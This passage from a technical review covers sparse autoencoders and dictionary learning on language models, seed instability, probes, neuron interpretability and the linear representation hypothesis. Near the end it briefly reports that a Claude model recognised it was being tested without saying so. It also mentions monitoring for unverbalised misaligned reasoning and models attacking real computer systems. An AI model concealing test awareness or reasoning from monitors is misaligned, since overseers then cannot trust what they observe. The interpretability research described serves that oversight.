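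Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 atoms on eight billion vectors and examined one with 4,096 atoms most closely. An annotator scored atoms and neurons out of 14 for how clear and consistent their activity was, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. Setting an atom to zero also changed the model's predictions as the atom's description suggested, for example with the atom for Arabic script.

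*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its first author was Templeton, who had built the dictionary of real words in 2020. Its three dictionaries had about one million, four million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, about as many as in Faruqui's sparse GloVe vectors, which had only 3,000 coordinates. For a few atoms, a language model rated how well examples from the atom's whole range of activity fitted its description.

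The best-known atom responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues set its weight to ten times the highest value they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the output as expected, but because the weight was so far outside the normal range, the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the atom in ordinary text.

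All these studies minimise squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, as Faruqui and colleagues did. The table compares the other parts of the studies' methods.

| Vectors | Charge on the weights | Control on atom length | How the weights are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, 2015 | sum of absolute values | small charge on squared length | search, either sign |
| BERT, 2021 | sum of weights | at most 1 | search, non-negative |
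| One-layer model, 2023 | sum of weights | exactly 1 | encoder, non-negative |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | sum of weights, each times its atom's length | included in the charge | encoder, non-negative |

Many later autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest weights for each vector. This method, called TopK, is similar to Arora's limit of five atoms per word.

Later papers acknowledge the word-vector studies unevenly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites Faruqui and colleagues, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites SPINE. Klindt and colleagues list NNSE, the 2015 vectors and SPINE in the same table as the work on BERT and Claude. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) credit Faruqui and colleagues with introducing the sparse autoencoder. That is a mistake, because the 2015 method searched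 for each word's weights and had no encoder. The objective carried over from the 2015 method, but the encoder came from separate work on neural networks, which SPINE had also drawn on.

### Different seeds, different atoms

A random seed sets an autoencoder's starting values. If training finds the features a model uses, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same vectors in the same order. They matched the atoms of each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder directions and once using the atoms themselves. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

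In a small Pythia model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms from separate training runs shared 42% of their atoms. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

Some of the unmatched atoms were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the other dictionary had no similar atom. A single dictionary can therefore miss readable atoms. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space rather than a complete list of a model's features.

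Klindt and colleagues describe a theory under which the runs should agree. If features add up linearly and only a few are active at once, sparse coding can recover them under certain conditions, though not their order. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for training on part of the data, but they had to assume that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

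Training can fail to find the true features even when they are known to exist. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active in each vector, and trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 atoms. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active weights per batch rather than per vector, recovered three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right atoms. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

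The seed results may depend on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the weights, found that over 90% of atoms were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with such a penalty are more stable than TopK autoencoders. The more stable autoencoders may be less accurate, however, since TopK did best on Korznikov's artificial data.

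Cho and colleagues instead blamed unsuitable training text and had each model generate its own. This raised the shared fraction to 29% for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 13% to 22% for collections of instructions. But ordinary web text usually did slightly better than text the models generated. On one web collection, the shared fraction ranged from 58% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 11% for one with eight billion, so the choice of text evidently doesn't solve the problem.

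The amount of training text matters more. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one Gemma model, the fraction of atoms that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's with much less data, so it's a poor guide to when the atoms have stopped changing.

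*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replies by returning to the rotation argument. Several atoms may lie in one small subspace that every run finds but divides differently. The study tested this with an artificial dictionary of 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. For the 20 in the plane, they found different features but similar subspaces. If this also explains the results in language models, the axes in the unstable part of a dictionary are partly arbitrary, like those of a dense word vector.

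These replies answer only part of the objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across random seeds, although common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable. It recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

Critics could have raised the same objection in 2015, because sparse coding of word vectors also has many local solutions. Running it twice on the same GloVe vectors and comparing the atoms would have taken little compute. Musil and Mareček later did this for ICA. Low overlap between the runs would have weakened any claim that the atoms were the basic components of word meaning, though it would not have changed the intrusion scores or the classification results.

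### Readable atoms from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting models' activations. A language model described 100 atoms from each dictionary, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text matched the description. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments were similar whether the weights were trained or random.

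A random network still gives each word a recognisable vector, so an atom can respond only to *serendipitous* and be easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance. They also found that atoms' activity spread more widely over different tokens in the later layers of trained networks, while most atoms in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

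So the experiment is stronger evidence against the average score than against the dictionaries. A high score doesn't show that an atom represents anything the network learned, but trained networks do contain more abstract atoms, which the score doesn't reward. The problem also varies by model. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

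This problem affects the word-intrusion test less. If every word had a random vector, the top words of an atom would be unrelated, and people could only guess which word was the intruder. An atom for a single word would have no group of related words to test. The earlier objection still applies, that random directions in trained vectors can also look coherent.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders, which used vectors from a trained language model, nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on readability and on two other tests. They scored 0.69, against 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders, at identifying known concepts from a few atoms, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one attribute of the model's output without disturbing others. They were further behind on reconstruction, at 0.79 against 0.85. The result on changing attributes shows that even success at changing a model's behaviour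 doesn't guarantee that training found special atoms.

One of these baselines, however, is not fully random. Each atom could move until its cosine with its starting direction fell to 0.8. An atom that has moved this far can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, far more than chance would give in a space of thousands of coordinates.

### Probes and practical tasks

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from a model's internal vectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on atoms with simpler methods on 113 datasets. They included hard conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, where one might expect a sparse representation to help. The atoms gave no consistent advantage.

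Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. Its linear probes on dense vectors detected harmful requests better than probes limited to a few atoms, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results seem to contradict those of 2015, when sparse vectors beat dense ones on all six classification tasks. But part of that gain probably came from the extra coordinates. A random-matrix baseline could have shown this. Vectors in a large language model already have thousands of coordinates, so adding more helps a linear classifier less.

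Dictionaries also lose information. In a 2024 forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces one layer's vectors. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Andrews had likewise found that rebuilding GloVe vectors from atoms lowered accuracy on analogies by a few points.

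Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to the negative results with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Unlike a probe, a dictionary doesn't need labelled examples of a concept that a researcher has already thought of. Yun and colleagues, for example, found their atom for converted measurements without looking for one. This is a good defence of using dictionaries to generate ideas, but researchers then have to confirm each idea by other means.

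### Back to neurons, and on to other tools

Goodfire, an interpretability company, now questions whether dictionaries were necessary. In an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, because some neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts had grown from one concept to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative ends were judged separately.

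In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would be active in a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

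The rotation argument doesn't rule out their conclusion. A network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what it computes. This is a reason to treat neurons as natural axes, and it doesn't apply to the coordinates of word2vec. If Goodfire is right, the case for overcomplete dictionaries of neurons becomes much weaker. The argument for neurons doesn't extend to the vectors that pass between layers, because the network doesn't apply such a function to each of their coordinates.

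The large laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety.

Anthropic, where Bricken and Templeton did their work, has developed tools that don't use a dictionary of atoms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Together they form an autoencoder whose code is text instead of a list of sparse weights. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped Anthropic find cases where the model recognised that it was being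 tested but didn't say so. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) confirmed the change of direction on December 3. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write out and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models do more reasoning without putting it into words, and that models have recently attacked real computer systems. These reasons explain why the team wants results sooner, but they are not evidence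 that sparse dictionaries fail.

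## Offsets and linear directions in language models (2023 to 2026)

In word2vec, the offset from *Poland* to *Warsaw* is the difference between two fixed vectors. Inside a language model, a word's vector depends on the surrounding text and changes from layer to layer, so there is no fixed pair to subtract. But each layer adds a vector to the one it receives. If adding the same vector turned *Poland* into *Warsaw* in one text and *China* into *Beijing* in another, the model would itself be doing the arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues did on word vectors in 2013.

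### From Poland to Warsaw in one layer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found additions of this kind. They studied models from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. A typical prompt gave the capital of Somalia as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. They tracked the answer by applying the model's output step, which normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities, at every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the top word was *Poland* at layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. Most of the models showed the same switch on the other two main tasks, capitalising the name of a colour and putting a verb in the past tense.

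The switch came from the layer's feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately and adds its output o to the vector x:

x_new = x + o

To test whether o depends on Poland, the researchers saved o and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless text, *table mug free China table mug free China table mug free*. The model normally continues this pattern with *China*, but with o inserted it answered *Beijing*. The table gives the results for all the words they tried.

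| Task | Example | Right word comes first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | *China* to *Beijing* | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letters | *brown* to *Brown* | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | *abandon* to *abandoned* | 7.8% | 19% |

The right word often rose in the model's ranking without reaching the top. The correct capital, for example, moved from about tenth place to third on average. When the vector had no effect, the model usually repeated the question word. This test allows that word as an answer, so the fairest comparison is with the 21% that Google's word2vec vectors scored when Nissim and colleagues also allowed question words. The vector for capital letters also worked in reverse, since subtracting it made the model write the word in lower case.

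The feed-forward layers mattered mainly when the model had to supply the answer from memory. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of them from BLOOM. Accuracy on the colour task fell by 73 points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word, but by 17 points when it could copy the word unchanged from the prompt.

### Where the addition fails

The intervention did not transfer well to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The vector for capital letters worked there, but those for capital cities and past tenses had weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues had picked the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium, so a better choice of layers for GPT-J might improve the results. Words split into several tokens also caused errors. For example, *Purple* is split into *Pur* and *ple*, and *Pur* begins many other words.

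Merullo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six further tasks, checking only the top words of each layer and not inserting any vectors. The question word never rose to the top before the answer when the model had to name an animal's kind, a person's nationality or a country's language. GPT-2 Medium still answered 71% of the language questions correctly, so it must find those answers in some other way. They suggested that the mechanism needs a one-to-one relation, as between countries and capitals, whereas many countries share a language. But being one-to-one is not enough, because the results for plurals were also mostly negative. Nearly every noun has one plural, and plurals are among the easiest relations for word vectors.

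### Measuring a concept and steering it

These experiments showed that one vector can act on many words, but they did not define what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction. The idea that models do this is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it covers at least three claims: that pairs such as *king* and *queen* all differ in the same direction, that a linear classifier can read the concept from the model's vectors, and that adding a vector can change the concept in the output without changing anything else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how these claims are related at a model's last layer.

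At that layer, the model has one vector λ(x) for the text so far and an output vector γ(y) for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that word y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

This resembles word2vec, with a whole text in place of the context word. They define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. Changing only gender, for example, gives counterfactual pairs such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*. The concept has a linear representation among the output vectors if the differences within all these pairs point in the same direction. Unlike the 2013 claim, this does not require the differences to be equally long.

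Classification then follows in one line. Dividing two probabilities cancels the normalising sum, so

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

If the offset between the male and female words has the same direction in every pair, one linear classifier measures gender for all of them. Using the offset also avoids a weakness of trained classifiers, which could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness if the French texts in their training data were mostly about men. That imbalance does not affect the difference between *king* and *queen*.

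The direction that measures a concept is not always the one that steers it. Suppose four words have these output vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | *king* (0, 0) | *queen* (1, 0) |
| French | *roi* (1, 1) | *reine* (2, 1) |

The gender offset is (1, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log odds of *queen* against *king* by 1, as intended, but it also raises the log odds of *roi* against *king* by 1, so it pushes the model towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender but does not affect language, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

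### The inner product that joins them

The two offsets in this example are not at right angles, but the angle means little because training doesn't determine it. As with word2vec, applying an invertible matrix can change the angles without changing any probability. Park and colleagues proposed a measure of angle that makes concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language can. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't vary independently, because a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

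They replaced the ordinary dot product with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The reasoning is that learning that a randomly chosen word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Multiplying a measuring direction by C⁻¹ then gives the steering direction. For the four words above, the coordinates have variances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, and C⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

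The method uses the same kind of rescaling as the first step of ICA. Requiring right angles doesn't fully determine the geometry, because it leaves one free number per coordinate. Park and colleagues had no principle for preferring another option, so they chose the simplest.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

They tested the theory on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Of the 27 concepts, 22 were relations from BATS, such as verb to past tense or country to capital. Four were pairs of languages, and one was the step from a common word to a rarer synonym, as from *bad* to *terrible*. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random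 word pairs.

Twenty-six concepts passed. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*, which showed no common direction. (The main text calls it the sole exception, while the appendix says that "some concepts" are not represented this way.)

Random pairs are a weak baseline. The test lacks Fournier and colleagues' control, which shuffles the pairs within each relation. The test therefore shows that capitals differ from countries in a consistent direction, but not that each country is matched to its own capital.

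As intended, the new inner product made most pairs of concepts nearly perpendicular, except for related ones such as the ten verb concepts. Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product also made most unrelated concepts perpendicular in LLaMA-2, but the new one was clearly better. For example, it gave common-to-rare much less overlap with unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a newer model, only the new inner product worked.

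Park and colleagues also tested measurement and steering directly. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from pairs of single words, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. They tested steering on 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with *king*. After "Long live the", adding a little of the gender vector made *Queen* the most likely word, and adding more removed *king* from the top five. The odds of *King* against *king* hardly changed, so the vector had little effect on capitalisation. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest addition made *woman* the most likely word and *queen* the second most likely.

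These results are stronger evidence than an analogy score, since the vector changes the model's output and leaves at least some other properties unchanged. But they concern only the last layer, where probabilities depend on vectors through a dot product. The theory doesn't cover the middle layers that Merullo and colleagues examined.

Parallel offsets also matter for classifiers that have to work in new contexts. In their model of shapes and colours, Yang and colleagues derived the error of a classifier that learns to tell squares from circles using only red examples and then has to sort blue ones:

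error ≈ Φ( −α‖u‖ / 2σ )

Here α is the cosine between the red and blue offsets, ‖u‖ is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the classifier's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u‖ is four times σ, the error is 2.3% for parallel offsets, 16% for a cosine of 0.5, and 27% for a cosine of 0.3, which is about the average for inflections in Google's word2vec vectors.

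### Concepts without a pair

Defining a concept by pairs of words does not always work in practice. For example, LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into two tokens, so the word has no single output vector. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) replaced pairs of single tokens with differences between the model's internal vectors, which also work for longer texts and for concepts that depend on context.

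A deeper problem is that many features have no opposite. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because nothing pairs with the bridge the way *queen* pairs with *king*. The survey also found that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it, and uses it to justify linear tools such as sparse autoencoders.

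Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to features such as being an animal. Each feature gets a vector with a length as well as a direction. A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} becomes a solid shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. In a hierarchy, the theory predicts that the step from a concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. For example, if *animal* is (2, 0), *bird* is (2, 1) and *fish* is (2, −1), the step from *animal* to *bird* is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to *animal*. Moving from *bird* to *fish* changes only the second coordinate, so the model's confidence in *animal* stays the same. The researchers estimated vectors for over 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that the vectors fit the theory.

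In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that both patterns are trivial in a space with many dimensions and that random data produce similar ones. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a solid with four corners, so finding such a shape proves little. The right angles can also result from how the concept vectors are computed. Suppose four words have vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular, as random vectors in a large space nearly are. If a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, *animal*, which covers all four words, is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and *bird*, which covers the first two, is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting *animal* from *bird* gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), whose dot product with *animal* is exactly zero, whatever the four words mean. A common control replaces the parent concept (here *animal*) with a random one,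 but this doesn't expose the problem, because the random concept doesn't include the child's words. Estimating each concept from a separate sample of its words weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical pattern is real but offer a simpler cause, which is that words close together in WordNet's tree occur together more often. In their fit for organisms, the association between two words falls by about 71% with each step along the tree. They proved that this rule alone makes the main directions of a word2vec-like embedding separate plants from animals first, and only then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested the prediction on up to 5,000 small trees for each starting concept. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's output vectors matched it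 much better than vectors with shuffled labels.

Vectors computed from the rule, without a language model, also approximately passed the right-angle test. Nava and Wyart concluded that the geometry may be useful to a model but need not have arisen for that purpose. Right angles are therefore poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. The steering experiments remain better evidence that a model uses a direction, because they change its output.

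### Months in a circle

Some concepts, such as the months of the year, don't fit on a line. If months co-occur more often the closer they are in the yearly cycle, December has to lie as near to January as January does to February. Nava and Wyart cite earlier theoretical work showing that such seasonal patterns in co-occurrence place the months on a circle.

When the months lie on a circle, no constant offset leads from each month to the next. If they are evenly spaced, 30 degrees apart, the offset turns by 30 degrees with each step. The offset from January to February is therefore perpendicular to the one from April to May and opposite to the one from July to August. The 12 offsets add up to zero, so averaging them, which helped with other relations, gives the zero vector. A constant offset also fails for longer steps. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0), the offset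 from January to July is (−2, 0). Adding it to April gives (−2, 1), whose direction is closest to June instead of October, which is six months after April.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They argued that these circles are irreducible, meaning that they don't split into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing only the part of the internal vector that lies in the plane of the circle changed the answers, which is good evidence that the models calculate with it.

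One reply is that a circle still lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. A linear classifier can pick out single months. The dot product with July's direction is 1 for July, 0.87 for June and August, and lower for every other month, so a threshold of 0.9 separates July from the rest. This defends the claim that models keep information in linear subspaces, but not the stronger claim that each concept has one direction and that adding a fixed vector changes its value, because moving round a circle takes a rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same, so whether the months count against it depends on which claim is meant.

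### When the output vectors take shape

A language model's word vectors, like word2vec's, start as random numbers. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output vectors of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B through 32 training checkpoints. It used a sparse dictionary whose atoms could move from one checkpoint to the next, while each word kept the same underlying weights. This made it possible to follow a group of words even as its direction changed.

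In all three Pythia models, the vectors reorganised most between training steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo's peak came at a similar point, 1% to 3% of the way through its main training, but didn't stand out clearly from chance. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the smallest Pythia's vectors. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and the classifiers could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000. The researchers note that this agrees with Papadimitriou and Prince, who compared input and output vectors with meaning, syntax and word frequency during training and also found that the vocabulary becomes organised early.

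The rest of the network learned grammatical number before the output vectors did. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer *are* to *is*. By training step 512, a classifier could tell from the internal vectors of the largest Pythia model whether the subject was plural in nearly every case, but the model itself chose between the two verbs no better than chance. The difference between the output vectors for *are* and *is* didn't yet point along the direction that encoded number. In the terms of Park and colleagues, a trained classifier can measure a concept before the offset between two words does.

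He and colleagues then trained four small models and changed how fast the output vectors learned. A faster rate made these vectors develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on final prediction quality. An early checkpoint that fails a test may therefore have learned the concept already. The study followed categories of words and did not measure offsets, so it doesn't establish when the offsets between pairs such as *king* and *queen* line up. That may happen later, since the transformers in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* were slow to learn analogies.
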